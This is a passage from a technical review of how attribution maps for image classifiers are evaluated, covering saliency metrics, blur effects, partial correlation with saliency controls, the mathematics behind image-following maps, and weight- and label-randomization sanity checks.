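**Spearman correlation** replaces each value by its rank before applying the same formula, $\rho(M,R) = r(\text{rank}\,M, \text{rank}\,R)$. The score depends only on the order of the values, not on how concentrated the map is. Christian and colleagues compared their models' maps with the gaze of 49 people on 200 photos. The two models with the best Spearman scores spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Slight differences between the models' nearly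 equal values were enough to rank the patches well.

**KL divergence** treats both maps as probabilities that add up to one:

$$KL(R\,\|\,M) = \sum_i R_i \log\frac{R_i}{M_i}$$

A lower KL divergence is better. The sum becomes very large wherever the reference is high and the map is close to zero, so KL mainly penalizes a map for what it leaves out. Guo and colleagues chose it as their second measure because they did not want to penalize an agent for marking objects that people can keep track of without looking at them.

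**AUC** works with any set $F$ of target points, whether fixations or the highest 5% of a reference map:

$$AUC = P(M_i > M_j), \quad i \in F,\; j \notin F$$

Like Spearman correlation, AUC depends only on the order of the values. A map scores well when its peaks fall on the targets, and low values spread elsewhere barely lower the score. **Shuffled AUC** takes the comparison point $j$ from the target points of other images, so marking the center does not raise the score.

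**Normalized scanpath saliency**, or NSS, is the average height of the map at the target points, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean:

$$NSS = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F}\frac{M_i - \mu_M}{\sigma_M}$$

Chance is 0. NSS rewards narrow peaks on the targets, and a haze lowers the score.

These preferences can reverse a ranking. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues tried to predict where people looked in 300 photos, and reported the following scores in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016).

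| Prediction | Pearson | KL (lower is better) | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited other viewers (extrapolated) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 |
| One other viewer | 0.53 | 6.19 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 |
| Center blob | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.00 | 2.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A map of where one person looked beats the center blob on every measure except KL, where it does worse than a blank map. One person looks at only a few places, and KL severely penalizes the map for missing places where others looked. An attribution map with a few sharp peaks would have the same problem.

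In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) worked out which map would score best on each measure, given the exact probability of a fixation at every point. For NSS, the best map consists of those probabilities. For KL, and approximately for Pearson correlation, it is a blurred version of them, because the reference is blurred. For shuffled AUC, it is the probabilities divided by the center bias. No single map scores best on every measure, so an attribution method can score below a control simply because its maps have the wrong form for the chosen measure.

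### Blur width and map resolution

Blurring a map can produce this kind of difference without adding any information. Christian and colleagues blurred each model's map by eleven different amounts and expressed the scores as a percentage of the agreement between two people. At the best blur, scores rose by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same, but only because each model's maps were blurred by the amount that suited them best. In one task, the score rose from 74% to 85% for a model that generates text with a transformer, and from 81% to 90% for one with an older type of generator. Blurring only the first model's maps would have put it ahead, 85% to 81%.

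The reference's blur also matters. Jia and Bruce trained the same network five times on the same gaze data, changing only how widely they blurred the target maps. On Judd's photos, NSS fell from 2.50 with the narrowest blur to 1.91 with the widest, while one version of AUC stayed between 0.895 and 0.899. A difference in NSS between two attribution methods could therefore come from smoothness alone, so it is worth checking whether their AUC scores differ too.

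AUC can also be unreliable when many places in a map share the same value. Jia and Bruce reduced a map to three levels and got an AUC of 0.57. Adding a little random noise to break the ties raised it to 0.77. Software that rounds a map or cuts off its low values can create these ties.

Resolution can affect the correlation much as blur does. A coarse Grad-CAM map is smooth, so it tends to correlate better with a smooth saliency map than a grainy gradient map does. A fair comparison requires averaging all the maps, including the controls, down to the coarsest grid among them, then choosing the blur for each map on one set of images and scoring the map on another.

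A fine grid also makes results look more certain than they are. A 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map stretched to 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, but they all derive from 196 numbers. The number of images is a safer sample size than the number of pixels. *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience*, an eye-tracking study, computes one correlation per scene and tests the differences across scenes.

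### Removing saliency with partial correlation

An experimenter who has measured what the decision depends on can test whether the attribution map predicts the measured effects better than saliency does. This is a better test than checking whether the map resembles saliency. To measure the effects, the experimenter divides the image into regions, alters each in turn and records how much the model's score changes. The experimenter then averages the attribution map and the saliency map over the same regions. This gives three lists of numbers: the map $M$, the effect $E$ and the saliency $S$.

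Partial correlation measures how well $M$ and $E$ agree once $S$ is removed from both. One way to compute it is to predict $M$ from $S$ with a straight line, do the same for $E$, and correlate the errors of the two predictions. A formula gives the same result from the three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{ME\cdot S} = \frac{r_{ME} - r_{MS}\,r_{ES}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{MS}^2)(1 - r_{ES}^2)}}$$

Suppose saliency has a correlation of 0.60 with the effect. Compared with map B, map A correlates slightly more with the effect but much more with saliency.

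| Step | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the effect, $r_{ME}$ | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with saliency, $r_{MS}$ | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Agreement expected through saliency, $r_{MS} \times 0.60$ | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| What is left, $r_{ME} - r_{MS}\,r_{ES}$ | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Divisor, $\sqrt{(1 - r_{MS}^2)(1 - 0.60^2)}$ | $\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.64} = 0.571$ | $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.64} = 0.784$ |
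| Partial correlation | **0.14** | **0.42** |

Map A correlates more strongly with the effect than map B does, but clearly less strongly once saliency is controlled for. The saliency map, made without the model, has a higher plain correlation than either and explains 36% of the variation in the effect by itself ($0.60^2$). Adding map B raises this to 47%, while adding map A raises it only to 37%, so map A provides almost no information beyond the saliency map.

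Something similar happened in real data when Christian and colleagues removed the center preference from their comparison with human gaze. On the description task, GBVS fell from 92% of the agreement between people to 21%, while spectral residual fell from 77% to 72%.

The map controlled for can also come from another model. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers for hair color, fluid around the lungs and Alzheimer's disease used a person's sex as a shortcut. They ranked image regions by importance to the suspect classifier and to a network trained to recognize sex. Then they correlated the two rankings after removing what both shared with those of a classifier trained on balanced data. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 and barely changed when the size and shape of the regions did. They fell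 when the training data contained more examples that contradicted the shortcut.

Achara and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. This is probably too lenient for smooth maps, because shuffling destroys the similarity between neighboring regions that both maps have. A stricter test compares each map with the effects measured on a different image, which preserves the smoothness and the center bias. This can raise the baseline well above nominal chance. Bylinskii and colleagues found that a fixation map from the wrong photo had an average AUC of 0.68, where nominal chance is 0.5.

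### Limits of subtracting saliency

Subtracting saliency also removes true relevance wherever the two coincide. A red stop sign is both conspicuous and important to a driver, but partial correlation leaves out the part of the sign's effect that saliency predicts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good attribution map has a correlation of 0.90 with the effect, and that the map and the effect each have a correlation of 0.90 with saliency. The partial correlation is then $(0.90 - 0.81)/(1 - 0.81) = 0.47$. A low value therefore means that the map's worth could not be established from these images, not that the map is worthless.

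The remedy is to choose images in which the parts that stand out are not always the relevant ones. An experimenter can make two versions of each web page, one with a prominent target and one with a dull target next to a prominent distraction. Clark and colleagues ask for benchmarks in which the informative parts blend into the rest of the image. They point out that artificial lesions added to medical scans can stand out, which makes the attribution methods under test look better than they are. It also helps to report the plain correlation next to the partial one, so readers can see how much of the agreement saliency accounts for.

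The calculation can also remove too little, because it subtracts only what one saliency model predicts linearly. If a map succeeded because it marked the center of the image, subtracting Itti-Koch would leave most of that success intact, since Itti-Koch has no center preference. Achara and colleagues therefore do not treat the agreement that remains in their study as proof of a shortcut. Experimenters should repeat the calculation with several controls, including a center blob.

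A control trained on fixations may instead be too strict. *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* examined DeepGaze II and two other such models, and found that they had mainly learned low-level saliency and high-level meaning. If the task is to recognize a face, subtracting DeepGaze II therefore removes much of the credit an attribution map gets for marking the face. A weak control is also risky, as the debate over "meaning maps" in vision science illustrates. In *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes*, Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate how meaningful small patches of a scene were, and combined the ratings into a map with the same format as a saliency map. Meaning maps predicted gaze better than a simple low-level saliency model, which seemed to show that meaning guides the eyes. According to *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect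 eye movements*, a comparison with a wider range of saliency models then exposed limitations. That study tested objects that did not fit their scenes and found that they affected eye movements, but not in the way that a version of the meaning maps predicted.

A design should therefore include both a low-level control, such as GBVS or ICF, and one trained on human fixations. If an attribution map keeps its partial correlation with the effect after the low-level control is subtracted but loses it after the fixation-trained control is subtracted, its success comes from the kinds of things people look at, such as faces and text. Only an intervention can show whether the model needed the face for this particular task.

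The measured effects may be biased, since blurring or covering a high-contrast region changes the image more than doing the same to a blank wall. Part of the 0.60 correlation between saliency and effect in the worked example could come from this. A map that only followed contrast would then seem to predict what the decision depends on. The alterations should therefore be equally large in conspicuous and dull regions and change contrast as little as possible. On the shopping page, an experimenter could swap the words "Buy now" and "Cancel" without changing the colors and sizes of the button and the link, then restore the words and swap the colors and sizes. An agent that reads the labels should follow the words in both cases, while one that relies on whatever stands out should click whichever one is large and red.

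## Mathematical reasons why attribution maps can follow the image

Several attribution methods multiply a quantity computed from the model by one that depends only on the image. Others lose so much information about the model that their maps mostly reflect the image. In both cases, brightness, edges or contrast can shape the map regardless of what the model has learned. Researchers have proved some of these results under stated assumptions, while others rest on approximations and experiments.

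### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Both methods multiply a gradient by the difference between the image and a reference image. In integrated gradients, this difference comes from the chain rule. As the reference $x'$ fades into the image $x$ along a straight line, pixel $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

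where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Adding this up over the whole fade gives the total change in the score, and each pixel's attribution is its own term in the sum. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ stays the same throughout, so it simply multiplies the accumulated gradient.

Gradient times input uses the gradient only at the image itself, with an implicit reference of zero. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, derive the same kind of product from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a polynomial. With only the linear terms kept, a pixel's share of the change in the model's output is its gradient times its difference from the reference. A linear model has no other terms, so the two methods give identical results for it when the reference is zero.

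Suppose a linear model multiplies three pixels by weights and adds up the results to get a score. The pixels are 0.9, 0.2 and 0 (black), and the weights are 0.5, 2 and 3. With a black reference, each pixel's attribution is its value times its weight, which gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0. The attributions rank the pixels by brightness, which is the reverse of their order by weight. Yet raising the black pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.3, six times as much as the same change to the brightest pixel.

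The zero correctly shows that the black pixel is the same as in an all-black image, but it is misleading about what the model relies on. If a classifier recognized a black cat by its fur, the map would be almost empty over the fur.

The same factor can turn meaningless gradients into a recognizable picture. If the gradients were pure noise with the same typical size $s$ at every pixel, the product would have typical size $s\,|x_i - x'_i|$. A slightly blurred map of its absolute values would then show the image's difference from the reference, which is the image itself when the reference is black. Experiments, including those that randomize a network's weights, have to test how far real gradients behave like noise.

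A different reference changes which pixels lose out:

| Reference value for every pixel | Pixel 0.9, weight 0.5 | Pixel 0.2, weight 2 | Pixel 0, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gray (0.5) | 0.20 | −0.60 | −1.50 |
| White (1) | −0.05 | −1.60 | −3.00 |

A negative value means the pixel lowers the score compared with the reference. With a white reference, the black pixel has the largest effect and the bright one almost none. But in each case, a pixel that matches the reference gets zero, however large its weight.

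*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the data average, training samples and a blurred copy of the image among the alternatives to a black reference. In a linear model, averaging attributions over many samples does not remove the problem, because it gives the same result as using the average sample as the reference. A blurred reference makes attributions depend on local contrast instead of brightness. The difference between an image and its blurred copy is large at edges and near zero in even areas, much like the center-surround differences in the Itti-Koch-Niebur model. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that no rigorous theory defines the best reference for an arbitrary image.

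The way software stores pixels can also act as a choice of reference. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that gave the same outputs for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks, as did integrated gradients with a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both when the reference was a black image. In the three-pixel model, subtracting 1 from every pixel and adding 5.5 to the score leaves every output unchanged, but the products become those in the "White" row because zero now stands for white.

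*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into the image's difference from the reference and the accumulated gradients. Computing the difference requires no model, so an experimenter can display it alone as an image-only control. If it closely resembles the finished map, the accumulated gradients may have added little.

Some newer methods keep the reference but change the route from it to the image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the difference between the reference and the image into components and adds the dominant ones before the fine details. On this route, a black pixel can brighten and darken again, so it can receive a nonzero attribution in a nonlinear model. In a linear model, the route doesn't affect the attributions.

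Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps, but their route also depends only on the image and the reference. The dominant components usually contain object boundaries and areas of strong contrast, so the maps may look cleaner partly because of the image itself. Kim and colleagues say that the mathematical argument for their route does not establish that the maps are faithful.

Grad-CAM has a similar factor because it multiplies its class weights by the grids $A^k$. A location where every grid is zero gets a score of zero, even if the lack of activation there affects the output. But the trained network computes the grids, so they depend on its learned parameters as well as the image.

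### Guided backpropagation and deconvolution

Guided backpropagation can return a copy of the image even when the network is untrained. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a network with one layer of filters and one layer that computes the class scores. All the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero.

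The argument starts with a small patch $y$ of the image and a filter with weights $w$, both written as lists of numbers. The filter responds only if $w^\top y$ is positive, which means that it points roughly in the same direction as the patch. Random filters point every way, so the ones that respond fill the half of the space that faces the patch. Their sideways parts cancel, and what remains points straight at the patch:

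$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}(w^\top y > 0)\,\big] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the filter responds and 0 otherwise.

The ordinary gradient multiplies each responding filter by the weight that connects it to the class score, then adds the results. About half of these weights are negative, so the filters mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights. The remaining filters add up to a multiple of the image patch they respond to, and the overlapping patches together rebuild the image. The class doesn't affect the result because the average of the positive weights is the same for every class.

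The theorem requires many filters, and the last step of its proof assumes that all patches have the same overall strength. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand color filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The filters must also be small. When the researchers instead connected every pixel to every hidden unit, 70,000 units produced a worse picture than 64 small filters.

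Deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's earlier method, deletes negative signals on the way back but ignores which filters responded on the way forward. In the same random network it returns noise, because it also counts filters that point away from the patch. Adding max-pooling, which passes on only the strongest response in each neighborhood, changes the result. The strongest response is usually positive, so pooling removes roughly the filters that deconvolution fails to exclude. This part of the argument is approximate, and Nie and colleagues expect recovery of the image to remain imperfect.

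For trained networks, the argument is heuristic. Nie and colleagues compared two randomly chosen units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that their incoming weights had similar histograms. They inferred that signals sent back from any unit in that layer produce nearly the same picture. This does not follow from the histograms alone, because two units can have the same histogram and still connect to different features.

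Their experiments are more convincing. For each of 10,000 photos, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution differed far less between classes than the gradient maps did. In another test, VGG-16 classified an imperceptibly altered photo of a panda as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two stayed almost the same. The trained network filtered out some of the background, so Nie and colleagues describe the result as partial image recovery.

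### Rules that lose information from the later layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a class score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on back to the pixels. One popular version, the $z^+$ rule, divides each share in proportion to the positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so each step multiplies the shares by a matrix with no negative entries.

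Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, which means that every starting point leads to the same pattern, apart from its overall size. Suppose each layer has two units. At every step, the first unit passes back 70% of its share to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes back 40% and 60%. The class "cat" starts at the first unit and "dog" at the second:

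| Steps back | Shares for "cat" | Shares for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

After three steps the two classes have nearly the same map. That map depends on how the earlier layers respond to the image, and those layers respond mainly to edges and textures.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. A real network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem describes a tendency, and only experiments can show how strong it is in practice. Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at the last layer with random vectors, sent these back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and measured how closely their directions matched. For most of the modified rules, the cosine similarity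 reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

The proof covers the $z^+$ rule. For rules that also pass on negative contributions, the evidence is mainly experimental. For guided backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues rely on both Nie's analysis and their own tests. The ordinary gradient avoids this problem because its matrices contain both positive and negative numbers. DeepLIFT, which sends back differences from a reference and lets positive and negative contributions mix, also avoids it. Using a different rule for only the last layers of VGG-16 made the maps depend on those layers again, but mostly by brightening or dimming large areas of the same picture.

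In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain both cases the same way. They show that guided backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule both delete terms that point away from the input, so the resulting map lines up with it. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that the map recovers the image even without Gaussian weights, as long as the weights favor no direction. A second theorem supports extending this result to deeper networks, but it assumes that the weight vectors of different units are at right angles and equally long. A trained VGG-16 meets these conditions less well than one with random weights, and its maps also resemble the image less.

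Zheng and colleagues dispute Sixt's account. They argue that it predicts the map will stay the same however the top layers are changed, but setting most of the weights in those layers to zero changed the maps greatly. This experiment may not refute the account, because a network with so few connections left could fail to meet the conditions of Sixt's theorem.

They also partly defend these maps. In a trained network, a map of a bird kept the bird's edges and lost the branches behind it, so it contained some information about what the network passes on. They then fed such maps back into a network in place of the photos. The network's original decisions were more reliable when the map alone was enough to reproduce them. Such a map can therefore help show what information reaches the later layers, but it's a poor guide to why the model chose one class over another.

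### Blurring and covering parts of the image

A perturbation map measures the effect of a real change to the input, but the size of that change depends on the image. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small area of a game frame at a time and recorded how much the agent's output changed. With $A(I)$ for a blurred copy of the frame $I$, and $M$ for a soft round mask over the chosen area, the altered frame and the score are

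$$I' = I + M \odot \big(A(I) - I\big), \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\big\|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores for the agent's possible actions. The agent's memory of earlier frames stays the same.

If the area and its surroundings are a single flat color, blurring does nothing. $A(I)$ then equals $I$ there, the frame barely changes, and $S$ must be near zero however the agent uses that area. It isn't exactly zero because the mask fades out gradually and slightly affects distant pixels. More generally, if a change to the frame can alter the output by at most $L$ times the size of the change, then

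$$S \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\,L^2\,\big\|M \odot \big(A(I) - I\big)\big\|^2$$

The last factor measures local contrast and can be computed without access to the agent. If the agent is equally sensitive to two objects but one has twice the contrast, the higher-contrast one will score about four times as high, as long as the changes are small, because the formula squares the difference.

A low score therefore cannot show that an empty area is irrelevant. An agent might steer its ship into a gap because there is no enemy fire there, but blurring the gap would leave it just as empty. To test whether the agent depends on the empty space, an experimenter would have to put something in it.

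Covering an area with a solid patch avoids the guaranteed zero but requires choosing a fill-in value $v$. In the three-pixel model, replacing pixel $i$ with $v$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - v)$. This is the same product as before, with $v$ as the reference, so the table of references also gives the results of covering each pixel with black, gray or white. A gray patch has no effect on an area that is already the same gray.

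With a real network, the patch's own color and edges can also affect the output. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring partly for this reason. A gray square might, for instance, make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. A high value in an occlusion map can therefore come from the patch itself, especially on a plain background, where its edges are easy to see. This is one reason benchmark rankings can change with the fill-in value.

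Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a feature with a reference value from averaging over the values it could plausibly have, given the rest of the input. The two methods agree only when the features are independent, which neighboring pixels are not. Averaging keeps the images realistic, but its results also depend on how predictable each patch is. If the surroundings almost determine what a patch contains, as in a clear sky, the replacement will look like the original and have almost no effect. The method would then give more importance to places that differ from what their surroundings suggest, which many saliency models also mark.

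### Gradients and the density of images

Plain gradients have neither the factor $x_i - x'_i$ nor the deletions of guided backpropagation, but they can still reflect something other than the decision. A classifier usually turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every score, it cancels out of this fraction. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$. If $g$ is a large multiple of the brightness in one corner, the gradient map will highlight that corner. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. It holds exactly for any softmax classifier.

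*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem with an altered VGG-19. Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores kept highlighting the upper left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network on purpose, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why its gradients look meaningful at all. They reinterpret $e^{S_c(x)}$ as an unnormalized probability density, a measure of how typical the image $x$ is of class $c$. Rearranging the softmax formula then splits the gradient into two parts:

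$$\nabla S_c(x) = \nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

The first part concerns the decision. The second is the same for every class and describes how the image would have to change to be more typical of images in general, according to the network's implicit density. A gradient map can therefore highlight an object's outline because outlines are typical of photographs, even if the outline did not help the model choose between classes.

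The split is exact, but Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that ordinary networks have learned a density close to that of real images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. Adding a training goal that brought the hidden density closer to that of the data produced clearer gradient maps, while adding one that pushed it away produced noisier maps.

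The clearer maps were also better at finding pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. Even when tested on the standard network, they did better than that network's own gradients. A map made without the model under study can score well if it captures what is generally important in the photos, as human attention maps did for object detectors.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy rather than in raw scores. The Atari blur score uses raw scores, which Greydanus and colleagues preferred because the maps were sharper. Adding $g$ to every action's score would change that map without changing how often the agent chooses any action. Gradients of probabilities avoid this problem, but they can still be erratic, because adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to a function changes its slope greatly while barely changing its value.

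Srinivas later revised the density explanation with Bordt and Lakkaraju in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They separate each image into a signal, which helps to predict the class, and a distractor, which is independent of the class. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie only in the signal. If the background carries no information about whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, the ideal classifier's gradient is zero there, however conspicuous the background is. A gradient map that resembles the object could then be faithful.

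The proof covers a classifier that knows the true probabilities, and its extension to real networks is a hypothesis. Srinivas and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold best for robust networks, which are trained to withstand small changes to the input. The division into signal and distractor also breaks down when the background helps predict the class, as it often does in large collections of varied photos.

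An experiment in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) suggests that standard networks can be far from this ideal. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other contained a meaningless square pattern. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

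Shah and colleagues call the error, in which the gradient marks places where the informative feature appears in other images of the dataset, feature leakage. They prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. If it also occurs in networks trained on ordinary photos, where the subject is usually near the middle, it could bias gradient maps toward the center even when a photo's subject is at the edge. A simple check would be to compare the map with a center blob on such photos.

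## Experiments that randomize the model or its labels

The proofs about guided backpropagation and similar methods assume random weights or idealized networks, so we need experiments to find out how far the results hold for ordinary trained networks. In the best-known experiments, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a network had learned and found that some of its attribution maps hardly changed. Later researchers agree that a map should depend on what the network learned, but disagree about how much change to expect and how to measure it.

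### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced **cascading randomization**. They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computed a new map for the same image. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left. Separately, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see which layers each map depended on.

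"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized its main model, Inception v3, in 17 steps. This model is a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The paper also used smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

They compared the maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman correlations, one with the signs of the attributions and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, contrast and pattern of each small patch. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, they compared three kinds of attribution map with pure noise on 50 photos. All four measures stayed within 0.005 of zero, so a clearly higher score means that two maps have something in common.

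Gradient maps changed when the weights did, and Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as sensitive too. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, as did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In another example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for one with completely random weights.

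With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird in a photo was still visible in the maps after several steps of randomization. Measures that ignored signs or compared patterns stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the image, while the random gradients scramble the signs. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result, especially for digits on a black background.

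The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues listed Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, but on Inception v3 Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation.

### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the training images, which broke the link between images and classes, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of these labels right. The networks could do this only by memorizing individual images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared the attribution maps for these networks with those for networks trained on the correct labels.

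| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed, but SSIM stayed high | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, outline stayed | Signs changed, digit stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Changed, but still marked most of the digit |

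Someone who saw only the maps from a network that had memorized random labels could easily mistake them for sensible explanations. The shuffled-label test is fairer to guided backpropagation than the weight test, because guided backpropagation's maps did change visibly when the labels were shuffled. A network that memorizes images needs to detect strokes and shapes, so a map that still marks the digit may be partly right.

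### The comparison with an edge detector

Guided backpropagation and its variants were the least sensitive to randomization, and their maps most resembled an edge detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything in an image except its edges and computed new maps. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full image.

They used a very small network to show how edges can get into a map without any training. It slides one random filter of 3 by 3 weights $w$ over a gray image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

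$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $l$ is the network's output and each $a$ is 1 if the filter responded at that position and 0 if it did not. In an even part of the image, the filter responds either everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge it responds at some positions and not at others, which gives a different value. The map therefore shows the edges, although the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they did not prove it.

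Their comparison made the edge detector a standard control, and later benchmarks often use a simple one called the Sobel filter.

### When the correct map looks like the image

An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background, and the digit determines the label, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit's strokes. An untrained network also responds to the strokes, since there is nothing else in the image, so a correct map for it would look similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this similarity is then not evidence for or against the attribution method. ImageNet photos may cause a milder form of the problem, because many show a single object in the middle.

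The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks that require a trained network to use something other than what an untrained one responds to.

In one task, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell altered images from intact ones. They gave an intact digit to this network and to an untrained one. Guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the two, although it produces similar maps for an untrained network and an ordinary digit classifier. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name what was added and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked whichever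 object the network had to name.

The last task used pairs of small ImageNet photos. One photo came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was always the class of the photo from the first group. For an untrained network and for one trained only on ordinary ImageNet photos, the maps covered both photos. After further training on the pairs brought the network to about 77% accuracy, the maps for an espresso next to a baboon covered only the espresso.

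Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation, because both pass on these tasks. Their evidence is example maps, without similarity scores over many images. The pairs task also helps guided backpropagation, because the network never had to classify baboons and so could learn to suppress them in its early layers whatever the label was. A method that shows what gets through those layers would then pass, but it could still fail to separate two classes that the network does have to classify, as guided backpropagation did with the boxer and the tiger cat.

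### What a randomized network still passes on

Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works down, so the lower layers stay trained for most of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a faithful map should then stay partly the same. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the randomized upper layers. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of lake, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map must leave it blank before and after randomization.

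One experiment kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12 and randomized the remaining layers five times. In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the lake and the grass were still marked irrelevant, and the outline of a fish and the details of a hat stayed visible.

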